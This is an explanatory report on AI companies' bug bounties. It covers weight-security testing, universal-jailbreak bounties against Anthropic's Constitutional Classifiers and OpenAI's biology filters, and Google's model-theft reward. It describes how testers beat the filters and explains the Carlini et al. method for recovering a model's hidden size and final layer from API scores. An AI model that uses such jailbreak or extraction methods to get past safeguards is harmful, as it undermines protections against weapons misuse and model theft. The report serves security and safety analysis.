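OpenAI's arrangement with SpecterOps, mentioned earlier, is of this type. It covers corporate, cloud and production systems, which matters because a thief might start with an office laptop, move into the cloud and end at the machines that run the models. A typical bounty report covers only one flaw in one place. OpenAI also uses the attacks to test whether its security team notices an intruder and responds well. Bounties are poorly suited to testing this. Anthropic, for example, requires bounty researchers to label their web traffic with their HackerOne names, which distinguishes them from real intruders.

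In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also preparing a security "sprint" with the firm Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses alongside OpenAI's teams. Pogorelec also describes an internal OpenAI program, Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes.

Hired testers fill only part of the gap. When OpenAI announced the SpecterOps work, it did not say whether the testers may phish employees, enter buildings or try to copy weights. Some threats are also hard to imitate under any contract. A tester can offer an engineer a fake bribe, but can't ethically threaten the engineer's family or spend two years becoming a close friend. Against those threats, a company has to rely on measures that work even when an employee gives in, such as requiring a second person's approval.

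### One web flaw under both sets of rules

Suppose an AI company's website can fetch a picture from any web address a user enters, and a researcher notices that it doesn't check the address properly. An outsider can enter an internal address and make the company's server contact machines that the public can't reach. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

The flaw could lead an attacker to the weights if the company's systems also have several other weaknesses. In many clouds, a machine can request a temporary key from an internal address and use it to prove its identity to other services. If an attacker gets the web server's key, and the key has more permissions than it should, the attacker may be able to search the company's storage and eventually reach a server that holds weights.

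The table shows how OpenAI's rules from July 2024 and Anthropic's from May 2026 apply to this attack if the website is in scope and the researcher uses only their own account.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Make the server fetch a page that the researcher owns | Allowed | Allowed, with the researcher's HackerOne name attached |
| Make it contact an internal address and see whether anything answers | Allowed if no confidential data appears | Allowed if the researcher needs this to prove the flaw |
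| Ask for the server's temporary key | Not allowed; anyone who receives confidential data must stop, report it and delete every copy | Not allowed beyond the minimum needed for proof; anyone who sees data by accident must report it and keep none |
| Use the key to look through storage | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Reach the weight server and copy a file | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Anthropic's rules on data are slightly stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic forbids researchers to download or keep anything they collect, so the researcher in the earlier example, who took one harmless file from an open storage server, would apparently have broken its rules. OpenAI forbids access to confidential data and other people's data, which might not include a harmless file.

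Under either set of rules, the researcher should probably stop after the second step. By then the researcher has good evidence that the website has a flaw, but none that the flaw leads to the weights. Someone who goes further risks losing the safe harbor, and the company can't easily tell from its logs whether a person copying weights intends to report the problem or sell the file. Even an honest researcher's copy would be dangerous, because someone could steal it.

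This complicates payment. OpenAI offers more for reports that demonstrate a flaw's impact, and Anthropic lets researchers combine several flaws in one report when that is needed to show impact. But researchers have to stop before they can demonstrate the most serious impact, so the company has to investigate the rest itself. Its engineers can look up what the key would have opened and rate the flaw accordingly, and a fair company would pay much more if the key would have opened a weight server. The researcher has no independent way to check what the engineers find.

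The report is still valuable. Once engineers fix the website, nobody can use this flaw to start the attack, whether or not the later steps would have worked. If the engineers also check the key's permissions, they may find and remove access that the web server never needed.

But the researcher has not tested the controls nearest the weights. The bounty rules stop the test before it reaches two-person approval, the narrow interface in front of the weights or the egress limit. The report would look the same whether these controls work perfectly or fail at once. If another attacker gets the same kind of key through a different flaw, the company will be relying on them. A hired team could test them by starting with a key supplied by the company and trying to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights.

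## Bounties that test a model's safety filters

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude most jailbreaks from their security bounties, but both run separate bounties for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one method that makes a model answer a wide range of questions its safety filters should block. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for one and OpenAI up to $50,000, mainly for jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information. Anthropic has published detailed results, while OpenAI apparently has not. These filters would not restrict a stolen copy of the model.

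### Why jailbreaks need their own bounties

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty, arguing that engineers can't fix them one at a time like ordinary bugs. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and people can word a request in endless ways, so training it to refuse one wording may leave many others working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

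In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said in 2024 that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks. He added that people broadly recognized that every deployed model was vulnerable to some extent. A company that paid for every jailbreak could therefore keep paying without running out of them.

Universal jailbreaks in dangerous fields are a narrower target for bounties. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that someone without scientific training would need a model's help with many separate steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak that gets one answer would not help much. The answers would also have to be detailed and reliable, because this person couldn't spot mistakes.

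Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. They don't present this figure as an estimate. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice a method that works on one question is probably more likely to work on the next.

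### Anthropic's first bounty and public demo

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safety filters it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the offer was invitation-only, made through HackerOne, and in line with the White House commitments. An earlier private program had paid for reports of safety problems in released models.

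The new filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model generates many examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the version tested in 2024, one classifier checked the user's question, and another scored the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through.

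Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as those of a model that had no safety training. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

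None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when the grader required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the filters. One report appeared to answer all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this result to a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long people had worked.

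The filters resisted attacks partly because they were too strict for a commercial product. They would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an improved version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though it added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

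Anthropic next invited the public to try. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in a demo from February 3 to 10, 2025, and spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

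Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack would be in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters. But a real attacker would have had more than a week.

### Anthropic's continuing program

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and asked invited researchers to test updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That program ended on May 18, and on May 22 Anthropic (2025) moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

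The program is now permanent and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers can apply at any time, and those accepted get free access to Anthropic's latest and most advanced model with its current filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four generations of filters. Testers again had eight questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. The oldest system protected the same model that was used in the May 2025 bounty, so its results probably come from that bounty, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say so.

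| Filter design | Model protected | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the question and the answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one if needed | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None with detail similar to an unprotected model's |
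| A check using the model's own calculations, then a stronger one if needed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Anthropic designed each new system to address a problem with the previous one. The earliest filters sometimes missed a harmful answer because they checked it without the question, so Anthropic had one classifier check both together. This increased the computation needed for filtering by half. To reduce it, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic first and passed only about 10 percent to the stronger one. In the newest system, a linear probe does the first check. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so it needs almost no extra computation.

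The newest system costs 3.5 percent as much to run as the oldest. In a month-long trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic.

The evidence that the newest system is also harder to break is weaker. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack that got six or more questions answered. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If the attempts were independent, testers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none even if the new filters were no better than the oldest. The newest system's advantage over the third is even less certain, because at the third system's rate testers would have found only about 1.7 such attacks.

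Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, moved money from partial successes to universal ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones for practice. These changes probably improved the test, but they make it harder to compare the results from before and after.

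### Jailbreaks for hacking

The US government acted on a much narrower jailbreak in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic says their report led to the export controls of June 12, which made it suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic examined the report and found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

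The episode showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several partners drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but didn't mention a reward in its announcement.

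### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run its biology bounties one model at a time. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI offered the same prizes for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for a user.

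The test for GPT-5.5, which opened for applications on April 23, 2026, had only five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that worked on all five from a new chat, without triggering moderation, in the desktop version of Codex. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000. OpenAI invited trusted biology testers and reviewed other applicants. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* says OpenAI wanted people with experience in security, biosafety or attacking AI systems.

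On July 9, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on July 27. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which makes their safety filters important.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any of these bounties, including how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Raising the prize for GPT-5.5 so late suggests that nobody had won it by July 9, but OpenAI didn't say so.

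The single-prompt rule makes a winning entry easy to verify, but someone trying to build a weapon could use a different prompt for each question. Even a clear announcement that nobody had won would not show that the filters can stop that approach. The $10,000 prize for GPT-5 covered it, but the rules for GPT-5.5 offered only unspecified smaller awards for partial wins.

### What it means when nobody wins

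A bounty without a winner sets a rough limit on how easy the filters are to beat. In Anthropic's first bounty, all 183 active participants failed. If each had a 1 in 60 chance of success, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that all of them would fail. So probably fewer than one in 60 people like them could have won under those conditions. But a rate of one in 300 would also fit the result, and many more than 300 people might try to misuse a popular chatbot.

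The time each tester spends matters as much as the number of testers. The 2024 participants spent an average of about 26 hours each. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system in the table took an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates, and the only one found for its successor took 100. The systems were different, but these figures suggest that many of the 2024 participants stopped too early to find a difficult jailbreak. Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of testing, which is low for an expert. A criminal group or foreign government could have much stronger reasons to continue.

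A bounty's results also depend on the testers' skill. For the third system in the table, no one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak that produced answers similar in detail to an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Without that footnote, a reader could have taken the bounty's result as evidence that the system had no such weakness.

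The testers also had some advantages over real attackers. In 2024 Anthropic described the filters' design to them, and for most of the program it told them which answers had passed and let them try again. Their failure is therefore stronger evidence that the filters work than failure by people who spent the same number of hours without this help.

Outsiders can check very little of this because participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic lets them say that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss the questions, the filters or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Some secrecy is necessary, since a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic also decides at its "sole" discretion whether a jailbreak reveals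 enough to earn a reward, and a tester who disagrees can't show the evidence to anyone else.

In June 2026 Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, it said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. With a private bounty, outsiders might never learn of such a dispute. Companies could publish the number of participants, hours and universal jailbreaks without revealing anything dangerous, as Anthropic has done for several of its tests.

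### Why the filters can't protect stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, including the linear probe, which only reads the model's calculations. These bounties therefore test a defense that works only while the weights are secure.

Anthropic's automated tests give some idea of how much protection a thief would avoid by running a stolen model without its classifiers. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86 percent worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, compared with 4.4 percent with them.

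SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in an OpenAI model. When OpenAI turned off the outer filters, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request from the start, so a bounty that tested only the finished product could easily have missed a weakness that would have immediately benefited someone who stole the weights.

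Labs also keep versions of their models without these safeguards. Anthropic used models that weren't trained to refuse harmful requests when it generated examples for its classifiers and graded the 2024 bounty, and SecureBio tested an unreleased version of Astra that had neither outer filters nor built-in biology safeguards. A thief who took the weights of such a model wouldn't need a jailbreak or further training, so a lab has to guard them at least as carefully as the weights of the model it sells.

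## Google's reward for reporting model theft, and an attack that recovered part of a model

Google pays outsiders who report ways to steal its models up to $5,000 before bonuses, a quarter of its top reward for an AI flaw. In the best-known attack of this kind, in 2024, researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total, using only paid queries and without breaking into any system. It is unclear whether the same attack on a Google model would qualify for Google's reward today, because it recovers only a small part of the model.

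### The rule of October 2023

Google extended its bug bounties to AI flaws on October 26, 2023, three months after the White House promises (Google, 2023). Model theft was one of five categories, alongside prompt attacks, extraction of training data, tampering with models, and inputs crafted to fool them. Google said it gave high priority to protecting its models because they often include sensitive intellectual property.

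A report qualified only if the researcher extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. This excluded models that Google had already published. It also excluded distillation and informed guesses about a model's size, because neither is exact. Google had good reason to exclude these methods, since any model that answers questions can be imitated to some degree and engineers can't patch that. But the rule didn't make clear whether a report would qualify if the researcher recovered only one part of a model exactly.

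The reward depended on how harmful and how likely an attack was. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which applied before October 2025, offered up to $13,337 for an attack that scored high on both. A high-impact attack of medium probability earned between about $3,134 and $5,000, and one of low probability earned $1,337. Google measured impact by privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. This scale fits model theft badly because the theft mainly harms Google rather than its users.

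In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) counted more than 140 reports about generative AI products and more than $50,000 in rewards in the program's first year. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's other bounties. Google therefore paid roughly $2,100 in total rewards for each report that led to a change. Many researchers wanted to submit jailbreaks, which were out of scope, and Google planned to study those through targeted grants instead.

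Brown and Jaycox also found AI flaws hard to reproduce, since a model may respond differently to the same input each time. If an attack fails when staff try it, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the attack works only rarely. Model theft should be easier to judge, because Google can compare what the researcher sends with the model's actual architecture and weights.

### The AI Vulnerability Reward Program

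Google moved these rules into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Rewards now depend on the product's tier and the type of flaw. The flagship tier covers AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), the coding agent Jules, and less central Workspace applications. A third tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

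| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks private information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting, convincing fake content on a Google site for other users to see | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
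| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to what a victim's AI system works from | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Takes data from resources that should be off limits | Less than $5,000 |

The $20,000 maximum applies to flagship products, and a rogue action in a standard product earns up to $15,000. Bonuses for a well-written or novel report can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. If the same bonuses apply to model theft, they raise its maximum reward to $7,500.

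Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, which groups model theft with phishing as "smaller issues", and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* both confirm the $5,000 cap. This is well below the $13,337 that the older rules allowed, at least on paper, for a likely and damaging attack. Google therefore appears to have lowered its maximum reward for model theft when it raised its top reward for AI flaws.

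The description of the category also changed. The 2023 rule covered a model's exact architecture or weights, while SecurityWeek describes the 2025 category as attacks that exfiltrate model parameters, without mentioning architecture. It is unclear whether extracting only part of a model would qualify.

Google changed several other bounties in 2026, but coverage of those changes mentions no change to the reward for model theft. That spring Google overhauled its Android and Chrome bounties, as Paganini (2026) reported in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, and in October it adjusted the Chrome rewards again. In November it added a $250,000 reward for taking full administrative control in its cloud.

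It is also unclear whether Google has ever paid for a report of model theft. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* says the AI program paid more than $890,000 that year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes $350,000 to that program and $890,000 to all AI-related rewards. By either account, AI made up at most about 5 percent of the $17.1 million Google paid in total. Neither outlet breaks the AI payments down by category.

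### Mozilla's price for the same finding

Mozilla runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' AI models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists its highest reward, $15,000, for "extracting or deducing a model's learned parameters and architectural details". That is three times Google's base maximum. Escaping the sandbox where a model runs code earns $2,500, a jailbreak earns $500 to $1,000, and getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions earns $100.

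0DIN therefore ranks these findings in nearly the opposite order from Google, putting model theft first. Google is mostly protecting users of its products, whom a rogue action can harm directly, while 0DIN concentrates on the security of the model itself.

The word "deducing" covers working out weights from a model's answers, without finding a file that holds them. 0DIN also doesn't require the parameters to be complete or exact. In mid-2026, its list included four Gemini models, nine Anthropic entries and 12 from OpenAI, so a researcher who extracted part of a Gemini model might have had two possible buyers at very different prices.

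0DIN's list is inconsistent. It marks weight disclosure as not applicable to BLOOM, whose weights are public, but not to Llama 4, whose weights Meta has also published. Presumably 0DIN wouldn't pay the $15,000 reward for downloading them. A more serious problem is that Mozilla doesn't own most of these models and can't give researchers permission to attack another company's servers. Researchers who rely on 0DIN's offer still have to check what the model's maker allows.

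### Why a model's scores reveal its last layer

The 2024 attack is the clearest test of what these rules cover. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer could calculate some exact properties of a commercial model from its output. The principle behind the attack uses only basic linear algebra.

A language model writes one token at a time. It first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden size. The final layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. In symbols,

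z = W · g

where g is the hidden state, W is the table of weights in the final layer, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The smallest Llama model, for example, has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its final layer expands 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores.

That expansion can't create new information, which is why the scores can reveal part of the model. For example, a tiny model might have a hidden size of two and a vocabulary of four words. An outsider sends it three prompts and sees only the scores.

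| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the score for "bird" is always twice the "cat" score minus the "dog" score. Anyone who knows two of the scores can therefore calculate the other two, so each row contains only two independent numbers. The outsider can conclude that the hidden size is two without seeing a hidden state.

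The same reasoning works for a real model. The researchers collect the scores for many random prompts and put them in a table, with one row per prompt. At first, they can't calculate each new row from the earlier ones. Once they have as many rows as the hidden size, every further row is a combination of earlier rows. The number of independent rows is the table's rank, which here equals the hidden size.

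Computers round numbers, so the later rows are slightly off. Carlini and colleagues handled this with singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The values drop sharply once only rounding errors are left, and the number of values before the drop is the hidden size. They tested the method on six open models whose hidden sizes were known, and the answer was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

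The table also contains the final layer, in a scrambled form. In the tiny model, the fixed relations among the four words come from the weights in W, but the outsider can't tell which pair of hidden numbers the model uses. The outsider could start from "cat" and "dog", or from "fish" and "bird", and describe the scores for every prompt correctly either way. The outsider therefore recovers W · G, where G is an unknown square table that mixes the hidden numbers. The model would give exactly the same answers if its final layer were W · G and its earlier layers produced hidden states that undid the mixing. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a transformer of the usual design, no one can recover W exactly from the scores alone.

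### What the researchers recovered, and at what cost

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that showed customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both features had ordinary uses, but by combining them over many queries, the researchers could work out the rest of the scores.

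The researchers tested five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024. The method also applied to Google's PaLM-2, but they published extraction results only for OpenAI's models because those were the only commercial ones they had advance permission to attack.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
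| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | About $2,000 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | About $8,000 (not carried out) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. The researchers compared the recovered layers of ada and babbage with the real ones and found them nearly identical, apart from the unknown mixing. The paper says in one place that the layer attack worked on all five models, but its results table says the researchers didn't run it on the other three, "to preserve security of the weights".

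The attack did not reveal training data, earlier layers or a working copy of any model. The final layer is also a small share of a model's weights, and the attack would usually reach a smaller share of larger, more valuable models. In the Llama model with about 7 billion weights, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2 percent of the total. In the version with 65 billion weights, which has a hidden size of 8,192, the share is about 0.4 percent.

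The hidden size tends to rise with the total number of weights, which companies often keep secret, so a competitor could use it to estimate how large a model is and roughly what it costs to run. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the final layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks. They were surprised that an outsider could recover any exact weights from a commercial language model.

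### The fixes, and what followed

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting any layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They disclosed the attack to every service they knew was vulnerable, and to several others that variants of it might affect. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper appeared in March 2024.

The paper describes several defenses but does not specify which one each company chose. A company could stop customers from adjusting token probabilities, or let them only ban tokens outright. It could stop customers from adjusting probabilities and seeing them in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add random noise to the scores, or attach dummy dimensions to the final layer to make the model look wider than it is. Every option makes the service less useful to honest customers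 or adds work for the company, and some make an attack more expensive without preventing it. When the researchers assumed an API that showed no probabilities, one version of the method still recovered the scores, with about 15 times as many queries.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time. That supports the decision to publish, since a thief could have found it too. The underlying idea was also older than the attack. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers in 2021 used the properties of a transformer's last layer to reconstruct a modified version of BERT, an early language model whose original weights were public. Carlini and colleagues showed that a similar calculation worked on a commercial model whose weights were entirely secret.

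The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer. The calculation works because the final step is a plain multiplication. Earlier layers include steps that distort or cut off the numbers, so the simple relations among the scores disappear. The attack is best understood as exploiting a flaw in two API features, which OpenAI and Google could fix or at least make expensive to exploit. It is weak evidence that anyone can copy a whole frontier model by querying it.

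### Would the attack have earned a reward?

The answer depends heavily on whether recovering part of a model is enough under a given rule. The table is for a case where an outsider used the attack on a confidential model in the program's scope, and nobody had reported the attack before.

| Program | Would it qualify? | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 | Perhaps for the hidden size, less likely for the final layer | $13,337 |
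| Google, October 2025 | Unclear | $5,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI's security bounty, July 2024 | Perhaps, if OpenAI chose to pay | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Perhaps | $7,500 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, mid-2026 | Probably | $15,000 |

Under Google's 2023 rule, the researcher could argue that the hidden size is an exact fact about the architecture. Google could reply that "the exact architecture" also includes the number of layers and how they connect. A claim based on the final layer would be harder to make, because the recovered weights are mixed in an unknown way and the researcher never has the actual ones. The 2025 category covers the exfiltration of model parameters, which include the final layer, but Google could still object that the researcher has only a scrambled version of one layer.

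The attack seems to fit OpenAI's 2024 clause on academic research better than its newer Safety Bug Bounty, though the clause did not guarantee payment. A model's hidden size, if secret, would also seem to count as proprietary information under the Safety Bug Bounty.

0DIN's description comes closest to covering the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which deduced some learned parameters and one architectural detail. 0DIN calls the category "Weights and Layers Disclosure", and the attack disclosed a layer, although the description could be read strictly as referring to a model's parameters as a whole.

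### Is $5,000 too little?

Google's $5,000 reward is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model's weights. RAND estimates that a leading state might spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation. Someone who could copy a Gemini model and was willing to sell it would not choose Google's bounty.

The usual defense of Google's reward is that it only has to make reporting worthwhile for people who would never sell a flaw to spies. Raising it to $50,000 would not win over a criminal who expects millions. Google is also paying for information about a flaw, not for the return of its weights, and buyers don't normally pay the full amount a thing is worth to them. Suppose a flaw gave thieves a one in a thousand chance of stealing a model that cost $1 billion to train. Fixing it would save Google $1 million on average, but if an honest researcher would report it for $5,000, Google wouldn't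 need to pay more.

The 2024 attack gives this reply some support. Carlini and colleagues reported what they found to every affected company they knew of, and their paper mentions no bounty. Google's current maximum reward, split evenly among the 14 authors, would have been about $357 each. They had other reasons to do the work, including a conference publication.

But the researchers also had salaries or university posts. Nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. An independent researcher would have to pay for the queries and cover their own living expenses in the meantime. For gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, recovering the final layer alone would have cost an estimated $8,000, more than Google's maximum base reward for a complete model. The reply applies only to someone who has already found the flaw and is deciding whether to report it. It leaves out the earlier decision about what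 to look for.

Google's rewards give researchers more reason to look for rogue actions than for model theft. Suppose a skilled researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding a rogue action worth $20,000 in a month, for an average of $2,000. To earn as much from model theft at $5,000, the researcher would need a 40 percent chance of success, and model theft is almost certainly harder. Other Google programs pay far more. Google (2025) listed maximums of $151,515 for its main and cloud programs, $250,000 for Chrome and $300,000 for mobile apps, and the top Android reward reached $1.5 million in 2026.

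Google has described rewards as a way to direct researchers' attention. When it launched the AI program, it hoped the changes would help researchers focus on the "highest-impact (and highest-reward-value!) targets" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). By that logic, a low reward steers researchers elsewhere. Google has also used Chrome's rewards this way. It cut some of them in 2026, and researchers told SecurityWeek that certain bugs now earned a tenth of the old amount. In October it quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact bugs, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, says the new focus is on complex memory flaws.

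These changes show what Google believes about rewards. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 offers a little evidence of how researchers respond to them. Participants submitted more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the AI bounty's first year. Higher rewards may have improved the results, but Google also chose the participants and brought them together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of higher pay from that of greater skill.

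The critics' case is weaker for thefts that begin with a break-in, because reporting the flaws that allow one can earn far more than $5,000. Google promised that a single panel would compare its abuse and security rewards and pay the higher one. In December 2026 it paid $75,000 for a flaw in google.com that let a researcher run code and potentially reach internal services (Arghire, 2026, *Researcher Earns $75,000 for Google.com Vulnerability*). *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes a cloud reward 50 times the cap for model theft. Either kind of flaw might help a thief reach weights if the compromised systems had access to them. Google therefore already pays well for many of the flaws a thief would need, even if the report doesn't mention a model.

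The low reward matters most for attacks like the 2024 one, which use only a model's normal output. Few researchers have the mathematical skill to find them, and those who do can usually earn more elsewhere. A higher reward would probably cost Google little, since it would pay only when someone succeeded, but it might attract worthless claims. Google had to pause part of its open-source bounty in October 2026 after a rise in automated reports, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. People could also guess a model's hidden size, which is often a round number in binary, such as 1,024 or 2,048. Google could discourage guessing by requiring a method its staff can repeat.

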